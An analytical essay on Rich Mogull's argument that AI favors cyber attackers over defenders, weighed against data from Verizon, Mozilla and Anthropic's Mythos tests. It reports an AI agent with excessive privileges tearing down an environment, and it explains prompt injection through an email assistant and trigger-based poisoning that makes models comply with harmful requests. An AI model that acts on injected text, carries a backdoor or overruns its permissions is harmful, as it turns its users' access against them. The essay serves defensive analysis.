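# Rich Mogull on how AI changes cyber attack and defense

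## Who Rich Mogull is and what he said before 2026

Rich Mogull is a computer security analyst who lives in Phoenix, Arizona. Since October 2025 he has been Chief Analyst of the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a not-for-profit membership organization that publishes guidance on securing AI and cloud computing (renting computers and storage from providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google). In 2026 he published three texts, one of them with co-authors, on how AI changes cyber attack and defense. He thinks AI currently helps attackers more than defenders, and that defenders should respond mainly by building barriers inside their systems rather than by trying to react faster. Before these texts, he had spent about fifteen years writing mostly about the cloud, and much of his thinking about AI comes from that work.

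### Career and interests

According to his Cloud Security Alliance biography, Mogull started out as a systems administrator and web developer, managed software development at the University of Colorado, and then spent seven years at Gartner, a firm whose analysts advise large companies on what technology to buy. In a June 2023 interview on the podcast Screaming in the Cloud, *A Renaissance Man in Cloud Security with Rich Mogull*, he described a Gartner note in which he advised clients to stop buying Oracle products until Oracle fixed its handling of security flaws. He recalled receiving "borderline legal threats" in response.

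He left around 2008 to found Securosis, a small analyst firm. Code for automating cloud security that he showed on stage at the Black Hat conference grew into a startup, DisruptOps. FireMon (2021) announced on 8 September 2021 that it had bought DisruptOps. FireMon's main business is software for managing firewall rules, which control which machines can connect to each other. Mogull became its senior vice president of cloud security and managed one of its products.

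Mogull worked with the CSA before he took a job there. He designed its training course for the Certificate of Cloud Security Knowledge, and in *Why I'm Joining CSA*, posted in September 2025, Mogull (2025) says he was lead author of versions 4 and 5 of its Security Guidance. Martin (2026), in *From Cloud to AI*, an article on the CSA's site, says Mogull started in October.

Mogull has worked for a security vendor and now works for the CSA, a membership body that publishes guidance and sells training. Its website has advertised half-price courses and certificate exams for Cyber Monday. Mogull's own classes have typically cost $1,600 to $4,500 for two or three days, according to *Announcing the CloudSLAW Patreon!*, his post about the free weekly cloud security exercises he also produces. Vendors also paid for some of his earlier research by licensing Securosis papers, though under Securosis's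 published research policy, a licensee pays only once the text is finished and may comment on it only in public.

Mogull sees the CSA job as freeing him from some of this. He wrote that he was no longer "constrained to only writing research people pay for". That's partly fair, but the CSA offers advice and courses, and it benefits when its audience feels in need of both. A warning about AI from its Chief Analyst is therefore less disinterested than a stranger's would be, and his arguments have to be judged on their merits.

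### How an intrusion works

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker can use, such as a subtle programming error or a storage folder left open to the internet. An exploit is the working code or method that takes advantage of it. When a software maker learns of a vulnerability, it normally issues a patch, a correction that each customer has to install. The flaw remains on a customer's machines until they install the patch. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers start using before a fix exists, so prompt patching doesn't help.

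An attack path is the sequence of steps that takes an attacker from a starting point to an objective. *The Universal Cloud Threat Model* (Farris and Mogull, 2024) describes a common one. The attacker finds an internet-facing server with a known flaw and exploits it. From that server, the attacker scans the internal network and searches for stored passwords or keys. If any of these give access to the cloud management console, the attacker can control everything the victim rents, and may copy the data, delete it and demand a ransom.

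A defender can break this path in more than one place. A patch would have closed the entrance. Segmentation, which divides systems into zones with few permitted connections between them, would have left the entrance open, but a scan from the captured server would have found little the attacker could reach. This difference is important to Mogull's later work. Defenders have to patch each new flaw before attackers use it, whereas segmentation also hinders an attacker whose exploit nobody has seen before.

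### Two forecasts, 2012 and 2017

Mogull was arguing for isolating parts of systems from one another long before generative AI. He wrote *Inflection* (2012) as a loose forecast of the next ten years in security and warned readers that it was partly science fiction. He expected "hyper segregation," in which systems are divided into isolated compartments, sometimes as small as a single running process. One of his models was Apple's iPhone software, which keeps each app in its own sandbox. He reasoned that software defines the network in the cloud, so adding a barrier there takes almost no capital.

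His boldest prediction was that detecting and responding to intruders would overtake the checklists and flaw-fixing that then dominated the field. Analysts would watch an attack, investigate it and stop it from one console, with some responses automated. He also disputed the old complaint that defenders have to be right every time and attackers only once. He argued that this holds only for the crudest idea of an attack, because a thief also needs something to steal and a way out. If defenders set tripwires throughout their systems, a single mistake can expose the intruder.

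The next day, a reader objected. Anup Ghosh of Invincea, whose isolation product Mogull had just praised, warned that the approach might create worse problems than it solved. Large companies already struggled to manage one desktop per user, he argued, and would quickly fail to manage countless separate environments with a policy for each. Small companies had nobody to do the work. His objection deserves some attention because he sold isolation software himself, and it applies to any plan that relies on many internal barriers.

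By 2017, when he published *Tidal Forces*, Mogull's thinking centered on the cloud. He named three changes, none of them AI, that were disrupting the security business. Phones and modern laptops had become much harder to break into. Email, file storage and other office software were moving to outside services. Companies were starting to run their own applications in rented infrastructure that, in his view, was far more secure than most corporate data centers. He thought the shift was helping Zero Trust spread, a design that allows no connection without explicit authorization, even from inside the company's network.

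He was less optimistic about people's ability to adapt. Vendors told him privately that they could not rework their products for the cloud, even when they wanted to, because shareholders would not accept the change in revenue. He thought practitioners needed years to update their skills, and companies needed even longer to change how they operated.

Mogull has been rather good at forecasting the direction of the cloud, but he has admitted a costly error about its pace. He told Screaming in the Cloud that DisruptOps had everything it needed to be among the first to sell tools that check cloud accounts for unsafe settings, but passed up the chance because he assumed Amazon and its rivals would soon eliminate the problem. "We thought that people would go further faster," he said. He now expected cloud security to take another ten to twenty years to get even close to maturity. His 2012 forecast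 has a similar weakness. He had predicted that the cost of attacking would rise dramatically by about 2022, but what he was reading in 2024 does not suggest that it did.

### The same three openings

In April 2024 Mogull and Chris Farris, a cloud security consultant, published the Universal Cloud Threat Model, a guide for organizations that need to know what to fix first. Mogull recalled in *New Accidental Research Release* (2024) that it began as a joke. He had wanted to make fun of exotic attack research, since nearly every real attack was "just the same 3 things over and over". The Universal Cloud Threat Model starts by distinguishing attackers who pick a victim from attackers who scan everybody and take what they find. Mogull and Farris hold that the second kind accounts for the great majority of incidents, even at banks and other attractive targets. Their "90/90" rule is that 90% of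 attacks in 90% of organizations are untargeted, though they say these numbers are a rule of thumb that nobody measured.

The paper does cite figures from Google Cloud's incident responders, who found credential problems in more than 60% of compromises in the first quarter of 2023, misconfiguration in 19% and vulnerable software in only 2.4%. If those shares are typical, finding software flaws played a small part in cloud break-ins at the time compared with credential problems. But the paper also cites a warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that attackers were turning to firewalls, file-transfer tools and other products at the edge of company networks, and finding zero-days in them. The agency added that many of those flaws were trivial to find.

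To rank the openings, Farris and Mogull offer a qualitative formula:

Priority = discoverability × exploitability × impact

A publicly readable storage folder is easy to find and exploit, and it may hold anything, so it goes near the top of the list. A public message queue can usually wait, because its address is random and an intruder has to know its message format. Two of the three ranking factors describe how much effort an attack takes, so a tool that made flaws much easier to find and exploit would change both the ranking and the authors' advice.

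Mogull came back to the subject on 24 November 2024, in *And then a not-a-miracle occurs*, written on his iPad in a hotel ballroom while he waited for his daughter's turn in an Irish dance competition. He had been catching up on about a dozen reports, some of them accounts of real breaches and others demonstrations of new attack methods by researchers. Every one, he found, began in one of three ways:

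- exposed credentials, such as an access key that a developer had left in published code
- excessive privileges, where an account could do far more than its job required
- a system that faced the public internet and had a known vulnerability

Mogull skipped over the "complex series of steps" that followed the opening with a "yada yada". He advised getting rid of permanent access keys, requiring a second proof of identity at login, and no longer putting vulnerable systems on the internet. He acknowledged that he and Farris might someday have to revise their priorities.

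This evidence is limited, since Mogull drew on a dozen reports on a Sunday morning, and incident-response companies and researchers choose what they publish. Still, he said he saw the same pattern every week, and it agrees with the Google figures on credentials. His 2024 advice is nearly all about how attacks begin. He skipped the complex series of steps that follows, which is interesting given what came later, because internal barriers act on those steps.

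### Remarks on AI, 2023 to 2025

Few of Mogull's statements about generative AI can be dated to these years, and most of those run to a sentence or two. None discusses at length either AI assistants for security staff or attackers who use AI. These gaps aren't evidence of what he believed, since much of his work took place in classrooms and on private calls with clients. In *Enterprise Governance Is Failing Cloud Security*, a Securosis post from the second half of 2024, he wrote that he took three to five such calls a week for one advisory firm alone.

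Mogull's fullest early remarks come from the June 2023 interview with Screaming in the Cloud, about half a year after ChatGPT's release. He had just been to the RSA Conference, the security industry's big trade show, and joked that AI would have taken over the show floor if the printers had been able to redo the banners in time. He didn't think anybody there had a product to match such banners. He blamed the buyers as much as the sellers, because customers who were still struggling with patches and firewalls kept asking vendors what they were doing about AI, and vendors, including the one he worked for, had to come up with an answer. When the host, Corey Quinn, said that much of the fear-mongering was overblown, Mogull agreed. He wasn't worried about "Clippy turning into Skynet", meaning Microsoft's old cartoon paper clip becoming the murderous computer of the *Terminator* films. He said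 AI was disruptive and nobody could ignore it, but it was one more technology that people would figure out over time.

That remark and his 2026 warnings are about different things, so the warnings are not a reversal. Skynet is a machine that turns on its makers, while in 2026 Mogull is worried about people who use AI to break into other people's computers.

His next known comments concern defense. In the spring of 2024, a Microsoft developer investigating a performance problem found a backdoor that somebody had spent years preparing in XZ, a compression tool used in many Linux systems. In *You are infected with Epstein-Barr. You are also infected with the next XZ*, which Securosis published that April, Mogull wrote that he was certain software he used already contained similar, undetected code. One of his suggestions, borrowed from the security writer Daniel Miessler, was to have AI run background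 checks on volunteers who contribute to open-source projects, looking for a history outside the project or signs of real human contact. He thought this would be far from perfect but would make a convincing false identity harder to build. He also suspected that AI might in time flag code that looked odd beside a developer's earlier work and pass it to a human reviewer. Even so, he did not believe any scanning tool would eliminate the threat, and he wanted more effort put into surviving such attacks.

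The Universal Cloud Threat Model, from the same month, has a short entry on generative AI under "up and coming" attacks, which it describes as uncommon but worth keeping in mind. The entry lists leaks of company secrets through training data, harmful or misleading output, and prompt injection, in which an attacker places text where an AI system will read it so that the system follows the attacker's instructions. The AI system is the target in all of these, and the entry does not mention attackers who use AI as a tool against ordinary systems.

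A few weeks later Mogull was dismissive of AI's role in cloud security. In *The Cloud Shared Irresponsibilities Model*, which Securosis published in mid-2024, he wrote that the field's next phase "won't be about AI", though the industry would have to do something with AI "to appease our machine overlords". He expected progress to come from cloud providers who shipped safer default settings and stopped charging extra for basic protections.

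His longest piece on an AI product was an admiring article about Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features. He wrote it in the summer of 2024 for the Apple newsletter TidBITS, where he is security editor, and summarized it for security professionals on 1 July in *On TidBITS* (2024). He was impressed by Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle requests too demanding for the phone. Apple designed the system on the assumption that a capable adversary would get physical access to those servers. A third party relays each request, so Apple cannot tell who sent it. An intruder who takes over one server cannot direct a particular person's requests to it, and each phone can check that a server is running the code Apple has published before sending it anything. Mogull called this "trust but verify on steroids" and couldn't think of anything like it at that scale. His praise fits his earlier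 preference for designs that limit what an intruder can do after getting in.

In his last statement before 2026, the 16 September 2025 post about his new job, Mogull called AI "yet another incredibly disruptive technology", arriving while emerging threats were having real effects and organizations still had their existing systems to secure. He did not say whether attackers or defenders would gain more from it. CSA members could now book a confidential call with him, and he invited questions on topics including how to adopt the most advanced AI models safely.

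## The February 2026 essay: why AI favors attackers

Five months after announcing his new job, Mogull (2026) argued that AI "empowers attackers more than defenders" and that a large part of current security practice would fail as a result. He made the argument in *Core Collapse*, an essay on the CSA's site dated 26 February.

The title comes from astronomy. A massive star holds itself up with the energy of fusion until its core turns to iron, which yields no energy when it fuses. Gravity then crushes the core in less than a second, leaving something denser. In Mogull's analogy, the failing core is most security teams' routine of finding flaws, fixing them and stopping whoever is using them. He expects an older and simpler defense, barriers between systems, to survive. He thinks the collapse will happen even if the AI investment bubble bursts.

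### A limited search against an unlimited defense

In this part of his case, Mogull compares the size of the attacker's job with the size of the defender's. He calls the argument mathematics, but it contains no measurements and no equations (those came in June).

Attackers set the limits of their own work. They decide what to attack, how many AI agents (programs that carry out many steps without supervision) to use, how fast to go and when to give up. A gang can look for one flaw across the whole internet, or pick one company and try every route in. Both are searches with clear limits and an obvious test of success, and Mogull thinks AI is exceptionally good at such searches. He also says AI makes unskilled attackers more capable and lets skilled ones take on more.

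Defenders can't narrow their job in the same way. They have to protect every system against every kind of attack for as long as the organization exists, and each new account or connection adds combinations to defend. AI can help them write safer code and better patches, but Mogull thinks their job remains close to unlimited.

Mogull concludes that an AI agent would favor attackers even if it were equally useful to both sides. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a company has 5,000 machines and an agent needs an hour to examine each. The defender has to run the agent for 5,000 hours, and run it again whenever the systems change. An attacker can examine only the 50 machines that face the internet, which takes at most 50 hours, and stop at the first success.

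This comparison leaves out several of the defender's advantages. The company already has its network map and source code, which an outsider must discover or do without. An installed patch closes the hole to every attacker. And, as Mogull argued in 2012, getting in is only part of an attack. His 2026 diagnosis is close to the complaint he was disputing then, although his remedy still depends on the answer he gave to it. His 2026 argument is therefore more convincing against defenses that rely on covering everything quickly than against defense in general.

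In contrast, Tang, Saade and Kelly (2024), writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, had concluded sixteen months before the essay that AI gave defenders a significant near-term advantage. *The Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Cybersecurity* said this was especially true for defenders who adopted AI early and exploited their knowledge of their own systems. It warned that they would have to keep investing to maintain the advantage, because sophisticated attackers were using AI too. The evidence came from published work and from anonymous surveys and interviews with security companies, consultancies and threat researchers. Google's charitable arm, Google.org, funded the project. Many of the participants sell defensive products, so their optimism deserves the same caution as a warning from the CSA.

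Tang and colleagues also wrote that AI had not yet given anyone new capabilities, only more speed, scale and completeness, and they put the use of AI agents as weapons on a watch list. Soon afterward, in November 2025, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, reported a state-sponsored espionage campaign that AI had largely carried out. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) calls it the first documented case.

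Most attackers used AI for more ordinary attacks. Anthropic gave Verizon data on 793 malicious users it had acted against between March 2025 and February 2026. The median user had sought help with about 15 attack techniques, nearly all well documented, and fewer than 2.5% of the observed techniques were rare. Anthropic placed fewer than 1% of these users in its two highest risk categories. The sample includes only people whom one company caught misusing its models, but it fits the 2024 description of AI as an accelerator of familiar attacks. It doesn't show that defenders gained more from that acceleration. The assumption that AI brought no new capabilities was out of date by April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview.

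### When both sides find the same flaw

To show where defenders lose time, Mogull imagines an attacker and a defender finding the same previously unknown vulnerability in widely used software at the same moment. The attacker has AI write an exploit and passes it to an agent, which works with other agents to get in, look around and chain further exploits until they reach something valuable.

The defender's AI writes a patch just as quickly. But the defender then has to test it, because a bad patch can take down a live website, and install it on every affected machine. If the software is a commercial product, the customer can't patch it until the vendor releases a fix. Meanwhile, the defender might write a detection rule or a firewall rule, but those also have to be tested and installed, and the flaw might be in the firewall itself. Mogull concludes that defenders can no longer rely as much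 on patching, or on responding to attacks that move at human speed.

AI speeds up the writing of both exploits and patches, but it does much less to speed up testing and installation, which only the defender has to do. Suppose an exploit used to take 14 days to write and a patch took 7, followed by 30 days of testing and rollout. That left the defender exposed for 23 days. If AI cuts each writing job to one day, the exposure grows to 30 days. But if the exploit had taken only two days before AI, the exposure would have fallen from 35 days to 30. AI lengthens the exposure only when it saves the attacker more time than the defender. Mogull assumes that it does, and he may well be right, but he gives no figures in the essay.

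Verizon's figures do show that installing patches is slow. They cover flaws that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lists as known to be used by attackers. Organizations took a median of 43 days to patch one completely, up from 32 the year before, and fully fixed only 26% of them, down from 38%. In every year from 2022 to 2025, between 60% and 70% were still open a week after detection, despite better tools and more pressure to hurry. Verizon suspects there is a practical limit to how fast organizations can patch. It links the worse results in 2025 mainly to volume, since the median organization had 16 of these flaws to fix, up from 11.

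Casey Ellis, who also works in the security industry, explains the delay differently in *Offense Scales with Compute. Defense Scales with Committees* (2026), published six weeks after Mogull's essay. Ellis attributes the asymmetry to the consequences of failure. If an attacker's AI fires a thousand exploits and 997 fail, the attack still succeeds with the remaining three. A defender whose patch fails may stop the payroll or disrupt a hospital, so every change goes through reviews and approvals. Ellis argues that no large company would let an autonomous agent rewrite its firewall rules in real time, while an attacker can release the same agent into that company's network without asking anyone.

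If the main problem is the number of things to defend, as Mogull holds, faster approvals will help only a little. Safer ways of testing and undoing changes could recover some of the lost time if the problem is instead the damage a mistake can do. Verizon's numbers are compatible with both explanations.

They fit less well with Mogull's line that "every day is day zero". Of the listed flaws for which Verizon's partner could detect attacks, nearly half were attacked almost every day of the year, and 80% of those dated from before 2024, so organizations had had about two years to patch them. A company that installed its overdue patches would still block many real attacks, however quickly AI produces new ones.

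### Flaws overtake stolen passwords

In 2024 Mogull ranked exposed credentials first among the ways into cloud systems. In Verizon's 2026 figures, which cover all kinds of systems, attackers most often began by exploiting a software vulnerability. They did so in 31% of breaches, up from 20% a year earlier, and began with stolen credentials in 13%, down from 22%. Vulnerabilities had never before ranked first in the study's 19 years. The percentages exclude breaches caused by employees' mistakes or misuse.

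The share for credentials fell partly because Verizon added a separate category for pretexting, in which an attacker invents a story to talk someone into granting access. Without that category, the credential figure would have been 16%. Verizon also started collecting more data in bulk on large extortion and espionage campaigns, which would have raised the share for vulnerabilities if those campaigns relied on software flaws more than other attacks did. Vulnerabilities would still lead without the new category, but only as the first step of a breach. Attackers used stolen credentials at some stage in 39% of cases, more than any other entry method Verizon tracks.

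Verizon's analysts point to the growing number of flaws and the limited capacity to patch them, and do not attribute the change to AI. The incidents took place between 1 November 2024 and 31 October 2025, which Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) noted was before the surge in AI-assisted vulnerability research. The analysts find it worrying that exploitation made up 32% of the entry techniques for which Anthropic's malicious users sought help. But phishing made up 44%, and its share of breaches has barely changed in years, so heavy use of AI for a technique doesn't prove that the technique succeeds more often.

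Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), goes further than this analysis. It claims that AI has cut the time attackers need to exploit known flaws from months to hours, but acknowledges that the data predate the latest models. The analysts chose the motto "Refinement, not revolution", which is hard to reconcile with the image of a collapsing star. Their figures support Mogull's claim that patching can't keep up, but can't yet show that AI is the reason.

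### AI agents as new places to attack

Mogull's second claim is that when companies install AI agents to answer customers or write code, each agent is one more system to defend, and an unusually hard one. Defenders can write rules about which commands to allow in older software because those commands have a fixed format, but a language model accepts ordinary language, and nobody can list in advance every sentence that might mislead it.

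Prompt injection takes advantage of this. Suppose a company's assistant reads incoming email and can also search the customer database. An attacker sends an email telling the assistant to look up a list of customers and mail it out. If the model treats the text as an instruction, the attacker has used the assistant's access without breaking into anything. Mogull compares this to remote code execution, a prized flaw that lets an attacker run commands on somebody else's machine. He warns that a misled agent can do anything it has permission to do.

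An AI agent with too many permissions can cause damage without much help from an attacker. In the podcast episode *Rich Mogull of Cloud Security Alliance*, Mogull discussed an outage involving Amazon Q, Amazon's AI assistant, with host Jeremy Snyder. He used it to explain how too much automation and too many privileges can let an agent tear down a whole environment while the person meant to supervise it is away. Excessive privileges were already one of his three openings in 2024.

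He also worries about poisoned data. Companies are gathering their information in central stores so that AI systems can use it, a practice known as grounding. An attacker who quietly alters one of these stores can change the answers that people and agents receive. As evidence, Mogull writes that Anthropic research showed "even large frontier models" can be poisoned with only 250 malicious documents.

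The experiments he refers to were narrower than that. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns. None was a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document began with normal writing, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random word fragments.

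With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger phrase and to behave normally without it. With 100 documents, the attack failed. Surprisingly, larger models did not need more poisoned documents. The 13-billion-parameter models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up just 0.00016% of their training data.

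Souly and colleagues also tried more purposeful attacks on a smaller scale. They trained an existing model of 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German when it saw a trigger, and found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. They also poisoned fine-tuning, the later stage that turns a raw model into an assistant, so that a trigger made the model comply with harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data. One of the models they fine-tuned was OpenAI's commercial GPT-3.5 Turbo. An attacker would first have to get access to the fine-tuning data, and the researchers say little is known about how practical that is.

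Mogull's sentence therefore overstates the result. Anthropic says in its own summary that it remains unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behavior. It also calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because attackers must commit to their documents before defenders inspect the data and the finished model. Part of Mogull's point still holds, since a bigger training set may not dilute a small amount of poison the way people had assumed it would. The study has little bearing on his worry about company data stores, because the researchers tampered with training data, not with the data a finished model looks up. Mogull gives no source for his claim that attackers already hide malicious prompts in websites and in downloadable add-ons for agents.

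### Strict limits around systems and agents

Mogull doubts that defenders can outpace attackers, so he advises them to change what the attacker has to search through. Each security boundary between the attacker and the objective gives the attacker's agents more to work through. He recommends segmentation throughout the infrastructure, along with decoys such as fake credentials, which work like the tripwires he proposed in 2012. These measures don't depend on knowing the flaw, so they address the problem of simultaneous discovery better than faster patching does.

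For AI agents he wants limits that are deterministic, meaning that the same request always gets the same answer. A model's behavior varies, so the limit has to sit outside it. In practice this involves several controls:

- A separate program checks each action against written rules that allow only what the current task requires.
- When an agent acts for an employee, its requests carry verifiable proof of who that employee is, so the agent can't open files the employee couldn't.
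- The agent runs in a sandbox, which contains the damage if something goes wrong.

If the email assistant's rules allow it to read only the record of the customer who wrote in, a request for the full list fails however convincing the malicious message is. This protection is weaker when the job is broad, because an assistant that has to read confidential mail and send replies can leak secrets without breaking any rule.

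Mogull also counts filters that look for prompt injection as deterministic controls, but that classification is more doubtful. *AI Security Invariants*, a Securosis post co-written by Ariel Septon of the firm Native, separates rules enforced outside a model from instructions and guardrails meant to steer it. Engineers can formally verify some cloud access rules. They can also make sure that a guardrail is switched on, but they can't guarantee that the model will then behave. A filter may be worth having, but it can't prevent an action as reliably as withholding the permission for it.

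Mogull concedes that adding boundaries to existing systems is complex and that some shared services remain hard to protect, especially the identity providers that handle logins for everything else. Anup Ghosh raised much the same difficulty in 2012. It is worst for organizations with the fewest staff.

### Handing the problem to somebody larger

Wendy Nather says those organizations live below the security poverty line, meaning they have too little money, skill and influence to protect themselves properly. Mogull's examples are school systems, regional hospitals and local credit unions, where the person responsible for security may also have another job. He believes that most organizations are below the line and that they will soon face unskilled attackers whose AI agents can find zero-days. Verizon's analysts share some of this concern, writing that mass production of even simple attacks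 could widen the gap between rich and poor organizations.

Mogull thinks they will have to either outsource or suffer repeated breaches. He argues that hiring a company to watch for alarms won't be enough, and that they will also have to move their applications and hosting to providers that can afford to defend at scale. He expects a wave of consolidation, with security contractors changing from human teams that use some automation to AI systems that humans oversee.

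Chris Farris, who wrote the Universal Cloud Threat Model with Mogull, disagreed with him in the Securosis post *AI Will Accelerate Your Tech Debt* on 22 March 2026. Farris accepts Mogull's account of the attackers' advantage but rejects his advice, because "You cannot outsource technical debt reduction." Technical debt is the future work that an organization creates when it takes shortcuts or leaves old systems in place. Farris argues that a security contractor, like a credit counselor, can explain the problem but can't undo ten years of design decisions or create boundaries in systems built without them. The more neglected the systems are, the harder it is to hand them over in a state that anyone could defend. He adds that AI has made new code almost free, so companies will produce more of it and take on more technical debt.

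Farris's objection is strongest against hiring a contractor to guard systems that stay as they are, which Mogull had already said wouldn't be enough. A credit union that replaces its old mail server with a hosted service gets rid of that server's problems. But a hospital with a custom scheduling program that nobody fully understands can move it to rented machines and still have the same confusing permissions. Rewriting or replacing the program takes money and skill that organizations below the line lack. Mogull's advice works for standard software that a hosted product can replace, but he has no good answer to Farris for other software. The objection also applies to his other remedy, because nobody can draw sensible boundaries inside a system they don't understand.

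Mogull himself acknowledges a different risk: if thousands of small organizations move to a few large providers, one successful attack can hurt all of them. He writes that he sees no alternative. Because he expects no new regulation soon, he says insurers and market pressure will have to keep the providers careful.

The risk is already visible. Verizon found that outside companies played a part in 48% of breaches, up from 30% a year earlier, though only some of these concern hosting, because the total includes breaches through flaws in purchased software that victims ran on their own machines. In one campaign that closely matched Mogull's concern, attackers obtained the digital keys that a sales tool called Salesloft Drift held for its customers, and used them to take those customers' data from Salesforce, a much larger platform.

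A small organization can't assume that an outside provider is well run, either. Verizon also examined third-party companies' cloud accounts and found that fixing half of the weak passwords and excessive permissions took almost eight months. Mogull's advice depends on choosing a provider that does better, and a school system with no security staff would have trouble telling which ones do.

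## The April 2026 briefing: what AI can do for defenders

In February Mogull assumed that AI would save attackers more time than defenders, but he had no figures to show it. Some became available six weeks later. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities and writing exploits for them. Anthropic did not release it to the public. Under *Project Glasswing* (2026), it gave early access to eleven large partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. This was meant to let them fix their products before attackers had a comparable model.

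In mid-April the CSA responded with a briefing for heads of security, *The "AI Vulnerability Storm"* (2026), and revised it on 1 May. Mogull wrote it with Gadi Evron, chief executive of the AI security company Knostic, and Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals. Many others contributed, so the briefing presents the group's views, and Mogull's own are clearer in what he has written alone. The group shares his view that attackers currently gain more from AI than defenders do, but it also thinks many security teams are overlooking AI tools that already work.

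### 181 exploits against two

Evron, Mogull and Lee report that Mythos wrote 181 working exploits for the Firefox browser, while Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model, wrote two under the same conditions. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, describe the test in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. They asked each model to write exploits for a set of flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147's JavaScript engine, the component that runs programs embedded in web pages. Mozilla had fixed all of the flaws in Firefox 148. Opus made several hundred attempts to produce its two exploits. In 29 attempts beyond its 181 successes, Mythos gained control of a processor register, which is a step toward a full exploit.

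The 181 figure counts Mythos's successful attempts, not distinct ways to break into Firefox. According to *Firefox 147*, an online description of the benchmark, the model had 50 categories of crash to work from, so it probably exploited some flaws many times. The researchers also used a stand-in for one part of the browser, without the sandbox that normally confines code from a web page. Against the real browser, an attacker would usually need at least one more exploit to escape the sandbox. Mythos can sometimes do that too. Carlini and colleagues describe a separate case in which it chained four vulnerabilities to escape the sandboxes of both the browser and the operating system.

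The test does show how quickly an imbalance that favored defenders disappeared. A month earlier, Anthropic had described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, but Mythos is good at all three.

Another result supports Mogull's February argument more directly. Mythos wrote working exploits for known Linux flaws without human help, starting with only each flaw's catalog number and the code change that fixed it. One of these exploits took less than a day and cost under $2,000. Carlini and colleagues say the same job has historically taken a skilled researcher days to weeks. Every published patch shows attackers where a flaw was, so a company that takes 43 days to install it, the median Verizon reported, gives them plenty of time to write an exploit.

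The group concedes in an appendix that although attackers now need far less time to exploit a new flaw, the damage from exploitation has not yet risen in proportion. Many of the most serious recent incidents involved stolen credentials, deception or compromised suppliers rather than zero-days.

### The 271 Firefox vulnerabilities

Mozilla also tried Mythos on Firefox, and the next major release, Firefox 150, fixed 271 vulnerabilities that the model had found. The briefing's revised version includes this figure but adds that only three of the flaws warranted entries in the public catalog of known vulnerabilities (CVEs), which makes the other 268 sound trivial.

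They were not. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), published after the revision, explains that Mozilla bundles the bugs its own staff find into a few catalog entries. Firefox 150 had three bundles, containing 154, 55 and 107 bugs. They total 316 rather than 271 because they also include bugs that Mozilla found by other means. Of the 271, Mozilla rated 180 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. The newsletter Resilient Cyber (2026) repeated the mistake in an otherwise careful review of the briefing, but Mogull left the mistake out of his June paper.

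Mozilla gives a high rating to bugs that ordinary browsing could trigger and that crash the program in a dangerous way. It doesn't normally build an exploit to prove that an attack would work, because it would rather spend the time on fixes. Most of these bugs would not be enough to take over Firefox on their own.

Mozilla had tried AI code reviews with older models, but too many of the reported flaws weren't real. In the newer system, an agent looks for a bug in a particular file, then writes and runs a test meant to trigger it. If the test doesn't trigger the bug, the system can discard the report. Mozilla ran many of these agents in parallel and connected them to its existing process for removing duplicates, assigning bugs and releasing fixes. It had already found serious flaws this way with Opus 4.6, so the results weren't due to Mythos alone.

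The results are the best evidence so far against the simple claim that AI favors attackers. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, up from 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, wrote in the announcement that "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively" (quoted in Willison, 2026). But the work took long days and code from over 100 people.

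One of Firefox's defenses supports Mogull's preference for barriers over faster patching. Researchers had previously escaped the browser's sandbox by tampering with prototypes, the shared templates from which JavaScript objects get their behavior. Mozilla locked these templates by default in the browser's privileged process instead of fixing each case separately. When its engineers read the AI's logs, they found many attempts to escape by that route, all blocked. This is one barrier in one product, but it blocked these attempts by a very capable model even though no one knew in advance which flaw the model would try.

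### Why so few Glasswing findings have patches

In his June paper, Mogull writes that fewer than 1% of the vulnerabilities found "across participating organizations" had patches during Glasswing's initial period. He offers this as evidence that AI finds flaws at machine speed while people fix them "at calendar speed". He adds that outsiders don't know how many of the flaws were exploitable or urgent.

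The figure matches one that Carlini and colleagues gave on launch day, but theirs covered only the potential vulnerabilities that Anthropic itself had found. Maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of those. Anthropic was having professionals check the most severe findings before reporting them, so most maintainers hadn't yet heard about the flaws in their software. The number is therefore very weak evidence of how quickly Glasswing's partners patch. Mozilla, one of the organizations with early access, had fixed its 271 bugs within weeks.

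Later figures show more clearly where the delay occurs. Anthropic reported in its *Project Glasswing* update of 22 May 2026 that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high or critical vulnerabilities. It gave more detail on its own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse. A Cloud Security Alliance note counts the reports and patches as of that date. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) counts them again nearly five months after the launch.

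| Anthropic's open-source findings | 22 May 2026 | Nearly five months after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities found | 23,019 | 26,153 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | about 2,550 |
| Patched | 97 | 202 or 421 |

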